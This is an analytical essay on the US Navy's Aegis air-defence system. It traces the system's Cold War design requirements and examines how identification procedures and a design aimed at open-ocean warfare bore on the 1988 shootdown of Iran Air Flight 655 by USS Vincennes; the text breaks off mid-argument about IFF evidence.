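# Aegis in the Persian Gulf: a ship defence system built against Soviet missile raids and used among civilian traffic

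## The Aegis system and the loss of Iran Air Flight 655

Aegis is the US Navy's integrated system of radar, computers, displays and missiles for defending ships against air attack. The first ship to carry it, the cruiser USS *Ticonderoga*, deployed in 1983. The Navy developed Aegis mainly to protect its aircraft carriers in blue water, the open ocean far from land and from most civilian traffic, where it expected Soviet bombers to attack with long-range missiles. In 1988 it sent an Aegis cruiser, USS *Vincennes*, into the Persian Gulf. The Gulf is a littoral setting, meaning coastal or enclosed water where land, civilian traffic and possible enemies are close together. On 3 July the crew of *Vincennes* mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

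One explanation for the loss is that Aegis worked in the setting it was designed for, but the Navy used it in a different one. Judging this explanation first requires knowing what Aegis does after it detects an aircraft and how much it leaves to the crew.

### From radar contact to missile

*AEGIS* (Flanagan and Luke, 1981) is an article in the technical journal of a laboratory that helped develop the system. It lists eight parts, which are the SPY-1 radar, a command and decision system, a display system, a weapons control system, a fire control system, the launchers, the Standard Missiles (surface-to-air missiles) and a test system that checks the rest for faults.

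Aegis first detects a target with its SPY-1 radar. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *AN/SPY-1 Radar*, an older radar rotates and picks up a target once per turn, so the ship needs a second radar to follow anything the crew intends to shoot at. SPY-1 has four fixed antenna faces and steers its beam electronically, so within moments it can search one patch of sky, update a known target in another and send guidance to a missile in flight. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* gives its capacity as more than 100 targets.

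The radar measures an aircraft's range, bearing and altitude but does not show what kind of aircraft it is. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the military inquiry, noted in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that the radar operators on *Vincennes* could not even tell a large contact from a small one.

Next, the computers open a track, a running record of one detected object's position, course, speed and assigned identity. The command and decision system merges data from several sensors into each track, and ships exchange tracks by radio data link. The crew sees the tracks as symbols on four large screens in the combat information centre, the room from which they fight the ship. In 1988 those screens could not show altitude as it changed, so crew members had to read an object's altitude as a number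 on a smaller display at their own consoles.

Either software or a person can then assign the identity. The software follows rules that the crew loads beforehand. One rule on *Vincennes* applied the label "assumed enemy" to unidentified aircraft at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and moving faster than 1,150 knots. Flight 655 was climbing through a few thousand feet at well under 400 knots, so the rule did not apply, and a sailor gave the aircraft its first identity by hand.

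If the crew decides to engage, the weapons control system pairs the track with a missile and schedules the launch. SPY-1 steers the missile for most of its flight. In the last seconds, SPY-1 points a separate radar, called an illuminator, at the target, and the missile homes in on the reflection. Since each missile needs an illuminator only at the end, a cruiser with four illuminators can keep more than four missiles in the air at once.

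On paper, this whole sequence could run without an operator. Flanagan and Luke wrote that the radar allowed engagement "from detection through interception without operator intervention", and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) still includes Aegis among the weapons that can select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions. The Navy wanted this capability to counter saturation attacks, in which more missiles arrive at once than the defence can engage in time. Soviet naval aviation had the Backfire bomber to deliver such missiles by 1975, according to Hone, Smith and Easton in *The Politics of Developing the Aegis Combat System, Pt. 1*. Defence against such a raid depends on reaction time, the time from detecting a target to launching a missile at it, which the Federation of American Scientists puts at under ten seconds for Aegis. Aegis is not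 unusual in being automated, as the *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) reports that at least 30 countries have defensive weapons with a supervised automatic mode for attacks too fast for a human to respond to.

The crew of *Vincennes* did not use the system that way on 3 July. The ship's data tapes, which Fogarty's team used to reconstruct the engagement, record button presses at many consoles. In the last two minutes, the sailor at the missile console asked for an illuminator more than twenty times and got none, because the officer coordinating air defence had not completed the authorisation. That officer kept pressing "engage" and getting a prompt to select a weapon. He found the right button three seconds after the captain turned the firing key. The sailor then got his illuminator, asked for spoken confirmation of the order and pressed a final button. The first missile launched three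 seconds later.

People made or approved each decision that led to the launch, and the software blocked the launch until they had. About seven minutes passed between detection and launch, so someone could have stopped it.

### What IFF can and cannot establish

The radar did not show an aircraft's type, so the crew's main electronic aid for identifying one was IFF (Identification Friend or Foe). The ship sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. *Vincennes* sent these queries automatically once a minute to contacts more than five miles away.

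The answers come in several modes, some more informative than others. Mode IV is an encrypted military reply that only a friendly aircraft with the right key can give. Mode II is also military but is not encrypted. Mode III is the ordinary reply that air traffic controllers use to follow airliners, though military aircraft can send it too. Mode C reports altitude.

A correct Mode IV reply identifies a friend with some confidence, but the other modes are much weaker evidence. In the Department of Defense report, Fogarty judged that only Mode IV could be used to decide whether to engage, and that Mode III was the least reliable because every aircraft can transmit it. Iranian military aircraft had replied in all of the first three modes and at times flew along civilian routes, so a civilian code did not prove that an aircraft was civilian. A missing reply was also inconclusive. Iranian fighters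 that threatened American ships in a clash on 18 April 1988 had sent no reply, but an airliner with a dead transponder would not send one either.

IFF is good at identifying friendly aircraft but poor at telling hostile aircraft from neutral ones. That may be nearly enough far out at sea in wartime, where there are few neutral aircraft. It is much less useful near an airport that serves both airliners and an enemy air force.

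Aegis matched the replies to its automatic queries with tracks. An operator could also send queries from a separate panel, where he had to set the range from which the panel would accept replies. That setting did not follow the target as it moved, so if he left it unchanged, he could be reading a reply from a different aircraft.

### 3 July 1988

Iran and Iraq were at war and both were attacking merchant ships. American warships had been escorting tankers through the Gulf since 1987. On the morning of 3 July Iranian gunboats fired towards a helicopter from *Vincennes*. The cruiser, under Captain Will Rogers, went after them with the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery*, entered Iranian territorial waters and opened fire at 9:43 local time. Four minutes later Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai and running 27 minutes late, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared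 with its airlines. It climbed inside its air corridor, a published route 20 miles wide at that point, and its transponder sent a civilian Mode III code throughout. On *Vincennes* an operator picked up a Mode II reply, probably from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attributed it to the airliner. The crew reported the contact as an F-14, an American-built fighter that Iran flew. They sent repeated warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies and got no answer. Crewmen told the captain that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, while the ship's data showed it climbing steadily. Rogers turned the firing key at about 9:54. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight nautical miles from the ship.

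The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the first official account, given by Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had described an aircraft outside its normal corridor, diving, at more than 500 miles an hour. If that had been true, there would be little to explain, because any warship might have fired on an aircraft behaving like that. But the tapes showed an ordinary departure, which leaves the question of how a crew with accurate data came to believe it was under attack.

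### Three versions of the mismatch claim

People who say that Aegis was in the wrong place can mean that the equipment was unsuited to the Gulf, that the procedures and training were unsuited to it, or that the ship should not have been sent there at all. Each of these can be true without the others.

Fogarty's Department of Defense report contains the best official support for blaming the equipment. He wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile unknown aircraft "were designed primarily for the open ocean environment", and that its weapons could reach further, and often react faster, than its sensors could evaluate. He was describing the Navy's identification tools in general, including IFF, rather than Aegis in particular. He concluded that Aegis had functioned as designed and that a captain who relied on its data alone might not have fired. When parts of his findings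 leaked that August, Time covered them under the headline *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

The statement that Aegis "functioned as designed" rules out a breakdown but not a mismatch, since a working system can still have been designed for another place. Crowe came close to conceding this. In his endorsement of the report he pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that its great advantage, the extra time its long-range radar gives, shrinks when the ship operates close to an airfield. He attributed that to geography rather than to the system, but the difference seems slight. A system whose chief benefit is early warning is less suited to a place that allows little of it, whoever is to blame. Crowe also wanted the large screens to show whether a contact was climbing or descending, which suggests a narrower complaint, that the data were good but poorly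 displayed for a decision of this kind.

Operational testing, in which ordinary military users try a weapon under conditions meant to resemble combat, can expose such a problem only if the testers put something like an airliner in the sky. A trial provides evidence only about the conditions it reproduces, so a crew that shoots down every target drone has not shown how it would treat an airliner. *Autonomy in weapon systems*, the Department of Defense's current directive on the subject, calls for evidence that weapons work as anticipated in realistic operational environments.

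The version about procedures and training concerns how the Navy taught people to use the equipment, not the equipment itself. Fogarty recommended that crews who must operate among commercial aircraft should train among them, real or simulated. He suggested flying some of the drones in missile exercises on airliner profiles, with the proper transponder codes, close to simulated hostile targets. Presumably he thought the existing exercises were insufficient. But a recommendation made after an accident does not prove what caused it, and sailors under stress can misread an altitude in the open ocean too. For this version to hold, training for the open ocean must have made the particular mistakes of 3 July more likely, or left the crew without a habit that would have caught them.

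According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history command, the Secretary of Defense approved the ship's deployment over the objection of Admiral Carlisle Trost, the head of the Navy. Cox adds that no Aegis cruiser had operated in the confined waters of the Gulf before. He does not give Trost's reasons. The objection supports this version of events only if Trost feared a mistaken identification, and he may instead have wanted to keep an expensive new ship out of narrow waters.

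Crowe defended the decision. Iran had Silkworms, large anti-ship missiles that it could fire from its own coast at a few minutes' notice. They would arrive within seconds, and he considered an Aegis cruiser the best ship the United States had for stopping them. This is a serious argument, because the Navy wanted Aegis for stopping fast missiles aimed at ships, and so part of the threat in the Gulf matched the design. In his endorsement, however, Crowe did not weigh this protection against the danger that the same ship might pose to airliners overhead.

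## What the design documents say Aegis was built to defeat

Crowe could recommend an Aegis cruiser against Silkworms because the Navy had always intended Aegis to stop fast anti-ship missiles. It started looking for such a defence in 1957, 26 years before the first Aegis ship deployed. Most of the published history comes from people who took part, many of them at the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) of Johns Hopkins University, which did much of the early engineering. They summarise the Navy's requirements more often than they reproduce them, and they were proud of their work. But several of their articles date from 1981, so they cannot have been written to fit the disaster of 1988.

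### From Typhon to *Ticonderoga*

In May 1957 the Navy asked APL how to defend the fleet against the air attacks of the 1970s. Gussow and Prettyman, two engineers who worked on the project that followed, write in *Typhon* that the Navy was concerned about Soviet nuclear weapons and fast aircraft armed with supersonic anti-ship missiles. It also expected those aircraft to jam its radars with radio noise. In 1958 Richard Hunt, an APL analyst, built a series of models of the weapons the fleet might face. Hone, Smith and Easton trace the Navy's recognition that it needed a system like Aegis to APL's 1958 forecast, in their chapter on Aegis in *The Politics of Naval Innovation* (Hayes and Smith, 1994).

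At the time, the Navy was bringing the Terrier, Tartar and Talos missile systems into service. All three needed a separate fire control radar for each target, and the ships already carried as many of these radars as they could hold. Under bad conditions, several minutes could pass between detecting a target and firing at it. Gussow and Prettyman considered even the shortest delay too long against a dense raid or missiles launched from submarines.

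The Navy responded with Typhon, which APL and Westinghouse began developing in 1959. One electronically steered radar would search, track and guide missiles, as SPY-1 later did. A long-range missile would hit bombers and jamming aircraft up to 200 nautical miles away. A medium-range missile, with a 40-nautical-mile range, had to be ready to launch within ten seconds, and the ship had to be able to launch another every ten seconds after that.

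Sources disagree about how many targets Typhon was supposed to track at once. The chapter in Hayes and Smith gives 20, whereas Gussow and Prettyman give several hundred. The figures may count different things, such as targets under attack and targets the radar merely followed. Even 20 was far beyond the older ships, which could carry at most six fire control radars, according to the naval historian Norman Friedman in Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty*.

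The electronics of the day were not good enough for Typhon. The prototype radar used 3,400 high-power amplifier tubes, and when the Navy tried it at sea, it was unreliable and could not detect targets far enough away. The Navy had cancelled the programme before those trials, in November 1963. A history by Flanagan and William Sweet, published alongside Flanagan and Luke's article, dates the end to 1962, probably because the Navy gave up its planned Typhon cruiser that year.

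The Navy still wanted a defence against the same threat, and in 1963 it started again with the Advanced Surface Missile System. Seven teams of contractors proposed designs, and in 1965 a group under Rear Admiral Frederic Withington combined their ideas into one basic system. Flanagan and Sweet wrote that the equipment going into *Ticonderoga* in 1981 had substantially the same architecture as that system. The main design choices were therefore more than twenty years old when *Vincennes* entered the Gulf.

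Development then waited while the Army and Navy investigated whether they could share a system. They decided they could not, and the Army's project became Patriot. In December 1969 the Navy gave the development contract to the electronics company RCA and renamed the system Aegis, after the shield of Zeus. Besides the Soviet threat, another reason to go ahead, according to Wilkinson (2001) in *APL's Contributions to Aegis Programs*, was that the Secretary of Defense had to plan for the retirement of the Talos cruisers in the 1980s and of 33 older missile destroyers in the 1990s.

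Aegis nearly failed for lack of money. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the Navy in the early 1970s, asked for a cheaper version and then considered cancelling the project. According to the chapter in Hayes and Smith, a successful test of the Navy's own new anti-ship missile, Harpoon, helped persuade him to approve Aegis. The missile flew under power in July 1972, which showed how dangerous such weapons were becoming. Zumwalt approved production in November. Congress and the Pentagon then argued for years over whether the ship carrying Aegis should be nuclear-powered. They settled on an existing destroyer hull with gas turbines, and the Navy commissioned *Ticonderoga* in January 1983.

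### The attack the Navy expected

The first Soviet aircraft to fit the forecast was the Tu-22 Blinder, a bomber that entered service in 1963. It could fly at one and a half times the speed of sound and carry a large anti-ship missile that NATO called the AS-4 Kitchen. The later Backfire could carry that missile and two newer types. APL had finished its first study six years before the Blinder entered service, so the designers were working from estimates of future weapons much like those the Soviet Union later built.

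The expected attack included submarines as well as bombers. Submarines could launch anti-ship missiles from much closer, which left the defence less warning. A drawing in Flanagan and Sweet's history shows missiles approaching an Aegis ship at high and low altitudes, some of them hard to detect by radar, with support from jamming aircraft and a reconnaissance aircraft. Dobbins and Luke wrote in *From Kamikaze to Aegis* that the surface fleet would face "heavy saturation attacks" in any major future naval engagement.

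*AEGIS, Shield of the Fleet*, a history by Lockheed Martin, which now makes the system, begins with the sinking of the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in October 1967. An Egyptian boat fired four Soviet-built Styx missiles at her and killed 47 of her crew. The attack came from a small boat near a coast, so it resembles the danger from Silkworms in the Gulf more than it does a bomber raid. The sinking may have made the case for Aegis more urgent, but it cannot have set the requirement, because the Navy had issued that in 1963 and chosen the basic design in 1965.

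The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, described the purpose of Aegis in the same terms as the engineers. *Opportunities for Improving Management of the Navy's Aegis Cruiser Program*, written shortly before the first ship was ready, describes Aegis as a weapon to protect carrier groups from air- and sea-launched Soviet missiles. Two years later, *Status of the CG-47 Cruiser and DDG-51 Destroyer Shipbuilding Programs* (1983) gives the cruiser's role as quick-reaction defence against enemy aircraft and high-performance anti-ship missiles. Neither summary mentions any aircraft other than enemy ones.

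### How the threat set the specification

Adelaide Madsen handled intelligence for the project. In a 1993 interview for the chapter in Hayes and Smith, she explained that the Navy had usually set the goals for earlier systems by asking what engineers could build. For Aegis it began with intelligence estimates of future Soviet weapons and asked what would be needed to defeat them. The resulting goals covered:

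- how many targets the system had to track
- how far the radar had to see
- how far away the ship had to be able to intercept a target
- how much jamming and deception the system had to withstand
- how much rain and chaff it had to work through (chaff is a cloud of metal strips that produces false radar echoes).

Madsen was recalling decisions from more than twenty years earlier, and she exaggerated how new it was to start from a study of the threat. Gussow and Prettyman show that Typhon had started the same way. But her list of goals agrees with the other accounts, and every item on it concerns an enemy or the weather.

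Farris and Hunt, in *Battle Group Air Defense Analysis* (1981), show how an analyst derives a number from a threat. Hunt is presumably the same Richard Hunt who made the 1958 forecast. The design was long settled by 1981, so their article illustrates the reasoning but was not the source of the requirement.

They imagine a raid by 60 enemy aircraft and missiles. The commander wants at least a 0.8 probability that no ship suffers damage, and an attacker that gets through has a 0.5 probability of causing damage. If the defence destroys each attacker with probability P, then an attacker survives and does damage with probability 0.5 × (1 − P). All 60 must fail, so:

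0.8 = [1 − 0.5 × (1 − P)]⁶⁰

Solving this gives a P of just over 0.99, so the defence must stop more than 99 in every 100 attackers. If a single shot has an even chance of hitting, the defence must fire about seven shots at each attacker, because the chance of seven misses in a row is 1 in 128.

This standard is very demanding, which explains why the Navy would pay over a billion dollars a ship. The calculation measures success by undamaged ships and assumes that all 60 objects are hostile, so a defence that also destroyed a passing airliner would score as well as one that did not. That was reasonable for the problem Farris and Hunt had set themselves, but nobody could use the result to decide how cautious a crew should be.

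### The five cornerstones

In 1969 the Department of Defense approved a paper that set minimum values for the system's main characteristics. If Aegis missed any of them, the department could review the project and possibly end it. Some of these characteristics came from the shortcomings of Terrier, Tartar and Talos, and the designers called them the cornerstones of Aegis. Flanagan and Sweet list five cornerstones and give a reason for each. Flanagan and Luke add that all five already appear in the 1959 requirements for Typhon.

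**Fast reaction time** was meant to counter fast, low-flying missiles. A missile flying just above the sea stays below the ship's horizon until it is close, so the crew has little time to respond. Time is short even when the ship detects the missile early. Phillips's *Battle Group Operations* gives the example of a missile that covers 100 nautical miles at three times the speed of sound in about three minutes. In that time the group has to track it, identify it, judge the threat, decide to engage, choose a ship, pass the order, launch, guide the defending missile and check whether it hit.

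Aegis was designed on the assumption that time is scarce and that a late shot is the main danger. But a faster system also lets a crew wait longer before firing. If one ship needs ten seconds to launch and another needs 45, the first ship's crew has 35 more seconds to decide. Fast reaction becomes a hazard near civilian traffic only if the crew uses the speed to fire sooner, which depends on training and orders.

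**High firepower** was for surviving a saturation attack and has little use unless enemies arrive in large numbers. The related ability to follow many tracks at once is also useful near a crowded airway, where there are many aircraft the crew should track but not fire at. Dobbins and Luke report that operators on older ships had been overwhelmed by the number of contacts on their screens and could not update the tracks by hand fast enough. Automatic tracking solved that problem both near the coast and far from it.

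**Resistance to countermeasures and clutter** was meant to let Aegis work in what Flanagan and Sweet called severe natural and man-made environments. Clutter means unwanted radar echoes, such as those from waves or rain. Gussow and Prettyman wrote that any successor to the older missiles would have to accept jamming as normal. Jamming makes an attacker harder to track but also reveals that he is hostile. Airliners do not jam, and the Navy could expect most Soviet attackers to have support from aircraft that did. This cornerstone therefore prepared Aegis for contacts that were hard to track but easy to recognise as hostile. In the case of Flight 655, the ship's radar tracked the aircraft without difficulty, but the crew misjudged what it was.

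**High availability** meant that the system had to be ready immediately when needed, because an attack might come without much warning. This was as true in the Gulf as in the Atlantic, so I see no mismatch here.

**Area coverage** meant defending the whole task force. Farris and Hunt explain that the ship must be able to hit crossing targets, meaning attackers heading for another ship. This requires long-range missiles and a willingness to treat an aircraft as a threat even when it is not heading for the cruiser. Of the five cornerstones, this one depends most on where the ship is. Far out at sea, the area within missile range contains mainly the task force and its attackers, but near a coast it can also contain airports and the routes to them.

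### A saturation attack in numbers

According to Friedman's account for Defense Media Network, older ships were easy to overwhelm because each illuminator had to stay on one target for the whole flight of the missile fired at it. Emch, in *Air Defense for the Fleet*, calculated that a missile at twice the speed of sound needs over a minute to travel 20 nautical miles.

The following example shows how this affects a ship's defence. The numbers are invented, although a few resemble published ones. Forty missiles cross a line 200 km from the ship at the same moment and fly straight at it at 1 km per second, so they would arrive after 200 seconds. The ship detects them all immediately. Its own missiles also fly at 1 km per second and never miss, and it stops launching 20 seconds before the attackers would arrive.

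If the ship launches t seconds after detection, the incoming missile is 200 − t km away. The two missiles approach each other at 2 km per second, so they meet (200 − t)/2 seconds after launch.

The first case is an older ship with four illuminators and a reaction time of 45 seconds. It launches four missiles at 45 seconds, when the attackers are 155 km away. These hit their targets at 122.5 seconds, which frees the illuminators. The crew needs another 45 seconds to assign them to new targets, so the ship launches again at 167.5 seconds and hits four more attackers at about 184 seconds. It has no time for a third round, so it stops eight attacking missiles and 32 reach it.

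An Aegis ship with the same four illuminators needs each one for only ten seconds per interception. It launches its first interceptor after ten seconds and another every six seconds, the rate of ten engagements a minute that Farris and Hunt assumed, until it launches the 29th at 178 seconds. Because the attackers are getting closer, launches six seconds apart produce interceptions three seconds apart. Four illuminators used for ten seconds each can handle one interception every 2.5 seconds, so they just keep up. The ship stops 29 attacking missiles, and 11 get through.

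Changing one assumption at a time shows where the improvement comes from and how much a delay costs.

| Ship | First launch | Illuminator needed for | Missiles stopped, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older ship | 45 seconds | the whole flight | 8 |
| Older ship with a ten-second reaction time | 10 seconds | the whole flight | 12 |
| Aegis ship | 10 seconds | the last ten seconds | 29 |
| Aegis ship whose crew spends another minute on identification | 70 seconds | the last ten seconds | 19 |

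Cutting the reaction time helps the older ship only a little. Most of the gain comes from sharing the illuminators. But once a ship can fire continuously, it loses one interception for every six seconds the crew waits, so a full minute of checking lets ten more missiles through.

With only one contact, the same Aegis ship could spend 170 seconds checking it and still launch in time. A rule that favours firing promptly, which makes sense against forty incoming missiles, gains almost nothing against one aircraft. On 3 July, *Vincennes* had about seven minutes to deal with one aircraft, although its crew was also fighting gunboats.

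The example leaves out jamming, misses, and limits on missile range and the number of missiles on board. A ship can detect an attacker at 200 km only if the attacker is flying high. Real crews would usually want time for a second shot, so they could not wait as long before firing at a contact as the arithmetic allows. The example is probably too favourable to the older ship, because Madsen told the interviewers that even 45 seconds had been an unrealistic hope for Tartar. It is also favourable to Aegis. Farris and Hunt allowed one minute for engaging a simultaneous attack and assumed that some targets would need a second engagement. Under those conditions, a ship firing ten times a minute could handle only eight attackers. Five such ships could handle 40, too few for the raid of 60 that Farris and Hunt considered.

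### The carrier group around the ship

Farris and Hunt argued that no ship should have to face such a raid alone. In their scheme, other parts of the group thin out the attack and spread it over time before it reaches the cruisers. If the 60 attackers arrive over four minutes instead of all at once, a single ship can engage 40 of them instead of eight.

Phillips describes the group that was supposed to make this possible. It had one to four aircraft carriers with about 100 aircraft each. Roughly a third of those aircraft, including fighters, radar aircraft, jamming aircraft and tankers, worked on air defence. The group also had three to six cruisers and destroyers with anti-aircraft missiles for each carrier. The fighters worked in an outer zone, 100 to 300 nautical miles away. Ships' missiles covered an area zone between 2 and 100 nautical miles, and each ship had short-range weapons for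 anything that came within about 5 nautical miles.

Both articles describe the fighters' job as finding and destroying attackers, and neither discusses sending a fighter to look at an airliner. But the arrangement made that possible, because a radar aircraft could detect a contact hundreds of miles from the carrier and a fighter pilot could fly up to it and see what it was. An airliner at 450 knots needs almost half an hour to cross the outer zone, so somebody would probably have had the chance to inspect an unknown aircraft before it came within reach of the cruiser. The cruiser's crew could therefore be more suspicious of anything that had got past the fighters.

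Aegis made the cruiser more dependent on the ships and aircraft around it, because the Navy increasingly thought of the cruiser as the group's headquarters for air defence. Rear Admiral Wayne Meyer, who ran the project from 1970, regarded the Aegis ship mainly as a command centre and only secondarily as an escort. By the end of 1974 he had persuaded his superiors to consider redefining the system so that its computers would direct the sensors and weapons of the whole group. A command centre relies on reports from other ships and aircraft. If the Navy sends the cruiser somewhere without a carrier's aircraft overhead, it still has its own radar and missiles but no pilots who could identify its radar contacts.

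This version of the mismatch claim is stronger than one based on distance from land, because a carrier group near a coast would still have had fighters to inspect contacts, while a cruiser alone in mid-ocean would not. How far *Vincennes* was cut off from such help in the Gulf depends on the deployment rather than the design.

### Merchant convoys, coasts and neutral aircraft

Some of the design history suggests that the Navy wanted these ships for more than battles in the open ocean. Flanagan and Luke claimed in 1981 that Aegis cruisers would be highly effective in many missions, including merchant convoy escort, shore bombardment, support for amphibious landings, surveillance, blockade, and search and rescue. Landings and shore bombardment take place near land, and the Navy was escorting merchant ships in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988. An official who sent an Aegis cruiser to protect tankers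 was therefore using it for a purpose that its developers had advertised.

The list deserves limited weight, though. It comes from the opening summary of a laboratory's article about its own product, published two years before the first ship entered service. It covers the whole cruiser, including its guns, helicopters and anti-submarine weapons, and the article sets no performance standard for convoy escort or any other mission near a coast. Convoy escort might also have meant protecting merchant ships in the Atlantic from the same bombers during a war with the Soviet Union, when few airliners would have been about. That task differed from escorting tankers between two countries at war while airlines kept flying overhead.

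The Navy also did not expect its carriers to stay in mid-ocean. In the late 1970s, according to the chapter in Hayes and Smith, Pentagon studies warned that carriers would have trouble surviving in places such as the Mediterranean and the Norwegian Sea. Critics would not have raised this if nobody had planned to send carriers there. The Mediterranean has busy air routes and neutral countries along its shores, but the planners seem to have assumed a major war, in which most airliners would presumably stay on the ground and an aircraft flying towards the fleet would probably be hostile. That assumption was safer in open water, but it was about the kind of conflict as much as the place.

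None of these accounts describes a requirement to tell neutral aircraft from hostile ones. Neither Madsen's list of goals nor the five cornerstones includes one. When Phillips mentions identification, he means separating friends from threats. Farris and Hunt come closest, including "ambient air and surface traffic density" among the conditions that an analyst should define before simulating a battle. But they do not say how the defence should treat that traffic, and it plays no part in their calculation.

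When the people who built Aegis explained what it had to do well, they wrote about speed, numbers, jamming, reliability and reach, and never about recognising an aircraft that the ship should leave alone. This suggests, but does not prove, that the requirements included no rule about neutral aircraft. The published histories describe the 1969 paper without giving its minimum values, and they mention the detailed operating requirement that Withington's group drafted without quoting it. Either document could have contained such a rule that later writers did not think worth repeating. The designers may also have considered identification a matter for the crew and its orders rather than the equipment.

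## How Aegis crews identified an unknown aircraft

By 1988 the Navy treated identification as a job for people. Crowe called it "still a matter for human judgment" in his endorsement of the inquiry. That July, a military expert told reporters for the Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* that Aegis was automatic in everything except identifying aircraft. The crew gave each track a label, then looked for evidence that would confirm or change it.

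### Identity labels

Fogarty's Department of Defense report mentions five labels that a track could carry: friendly, "unknown pending", "unknown evaluated", "unknown assumed enemy" and hostile. Fogarty does not define them. Presumably "pending" meant that nobody had yet judged the contact, "evaluated" that somebody had tried and could not decide, and "assumed enemy" that the crew would treat the aircraft as an enemy until they learned otherwise. The orders also contained a test for calling an aircraft commercial.

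Under an air defence order of May 1988, American ships in the Gulf gave this last label to every track that originated in Iran, whatever the aircraft's speed, height or behaviour. On 3 July a sailor on *Vincennes* applied it to Flight 655 in the first minute, as the airliner crossed the coast. Seven minutes later, just after the missiles launched, the operator at the same console gave it to an Iranian C-130 transport leaving the same airport. A fighter would have received it too, so the captain could learn from the label only where an aircraft had come from.

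The label "assumed enemy" did not by itself permit a crew to fire. The rules of engagement required the captain to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile and engaging it, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. On *Vincennes*, only Rogers or his tactical action officer, who directed the fighting on his behalf, could release weapons. But a captain has to infer intent from an aircraft's behaviour, and a crew that already assumes the aircraft is an enemy may be more likely to see ambiguous behaviour as a threat.

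People who worked on Aegis also tended to describe identification as a choice between two sides. In *APL Sea Duty with the Surface Fleet* (1986), McCloskey praised the system for keeping track of large numbers of aircraft as friend or foe, "or unknown until identified". He was reporting on a fleet exercise in which dozens of aircraft played friends and enemies, and he mentions none that played neutrals. He was a senior member of the laboratory's staff, so his article is evidence of how its people talked about identification, not of what the software could record.

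### Rules and modes that the crew could set

Fogarty's team listed the rules the crew had set the software to follow on 3 July, but censors blacked out parts of the list before publication. The visible rules were for assigning identities, raising alerts and sending IFF queries.

The identification rule for very high and very fast aircraft applied only to tracks still labelled "unknown pending" or "unknown evaluated", not to those a sailor had already given a firmer label.

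Two alert rules were supposed to warn an operator about incoming aircraft, one at 45 to 55 miles and the other at 15 to 30 miles. The radar detected Flight 655 at 47 miles and tracked it in through both bands, yet according to the data tapes no aircraft triggered an alert. Fogarty's report does not explain why, though the rules may have had further conditions that censors removed from the report.

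The tapes also show that the airliner was marked "tactically significant" in the ship's system in the second minute. Fogarty does not define this term either, or make clear whether a person or the software made the entry. The label probably gave the track priority for attention rather than identifying the aircraft.

Little is public about the modes in which a crew could run the weapons. One of the ship's two close-in guns, a last defence against missiles, was out of order. The other was in automatic anti-aircraft mode with "hold fire" on, so it could not shoot until someone released it. Operators carried out the missile launch by hand. It is unclear whether the crew had also loaded a rule for engaging some targets automatically, because the missing parts of the list could have included one.

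### Whether "hostile by default" is accurate

The phrase "hostile by default" could refer to the software, the standing order or the habits of crews, but it does not describe the software well. A reference article from EBSCO, a publisher of library databases, says the Aegis system itself tentatively identified Flight 655 as a possible threat. According to the timeline in the Department of Defense report, however, a sailor following the May order gave the track that label, which was its first identity. The censored settings leave some doubt only about what else the software might have done.

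The phrase fits the order much better, at least for aircraft coming from Iran. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, evidently thought the order was too broad. In his endorsement of the inquiry, he directed staff to correct it, putting the word "all" in quotation marks. He also seems to have wanted a different test for commercial aircraft, but the censors removed the details.

Crowe's endorsement suggests that an aircraft would have remained a target by default if the crew learned nothing more about it. He argued that if nobody had reported an F-14, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it just as he would an F-14. Crowe wrote that Rogers was entitled to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise", and the proof never came.

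Crowe was defending Rogers, though, and he was guessing about what would have happened. The mistaken report of an F-14 did affect at least one decision. When Rogers asked for approval to fire, he and his staff described the aircraft as an F-14, and Fogarty lists this among the reasons the admiral commanding the force agreed. The admiral might have asked more questions if they had described the aircraft as unidentified.

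Crews in the Gulf must have dismissed a great many airliners without calling them on the radio. In the month before the shootdown, American ships there challenged aircraft 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in a single week that July, though many of them would have been nowhere near a warship.

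The frigate USS *Sides*, in the same force and about 18 miles from *Vincennes*, watched the same aircraft. One of her sailors read its civilian IFF code and concluded that it was a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for this regular Iranian service. Cox writes that her captain, David Carlson, judged it to be an airliner because it was climbing steadily and giving off no F-14 signals, but did not say so because he assumed that *Vincennes* had better information. Fogarty reports only that Carlson considered it no threat, partly because F-14s were poor at attacking ships, so he may not have ruled out a fighter. Either way, a crew under the May order could still conclude that an Iranian aircraft was not attacking. But *Sides* was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for her.

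Rogers had told his superiors that he would engage at 20 miles, but he held fire when the aircraft reached that range. About a minute earlier, an officer had stood up and called out that it might be commercial, and Rogers had raised his hand to acknowledge him. By then most of the team believed they were watching an F-14. A crew could have made this specific mistake without a default of treating unidentified aircraft as hostile. The default mattered because the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy even if somebody had corrected the mistake.

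### What the available evidence could distinguish

A friendly aircraft carries the right codes, its pilot listens on the right frequencies and its own side knows its plans. Neither an enemy nor an airliner has made these arrangements, so evidence that they are missing rules out a friend but doesn't distinguish an enemy from an airliner.

The clearest example is identification friend or foe (IFF). Suppose that 5% of friendly aircraft fail to send the encrypted military reply because of faults or wrong settings, and that enemy aircraft and airliners never send it. An enemy is then 20 times as likely as a friend to be silent, but an airliner is just as likely to be silent as an enemy.

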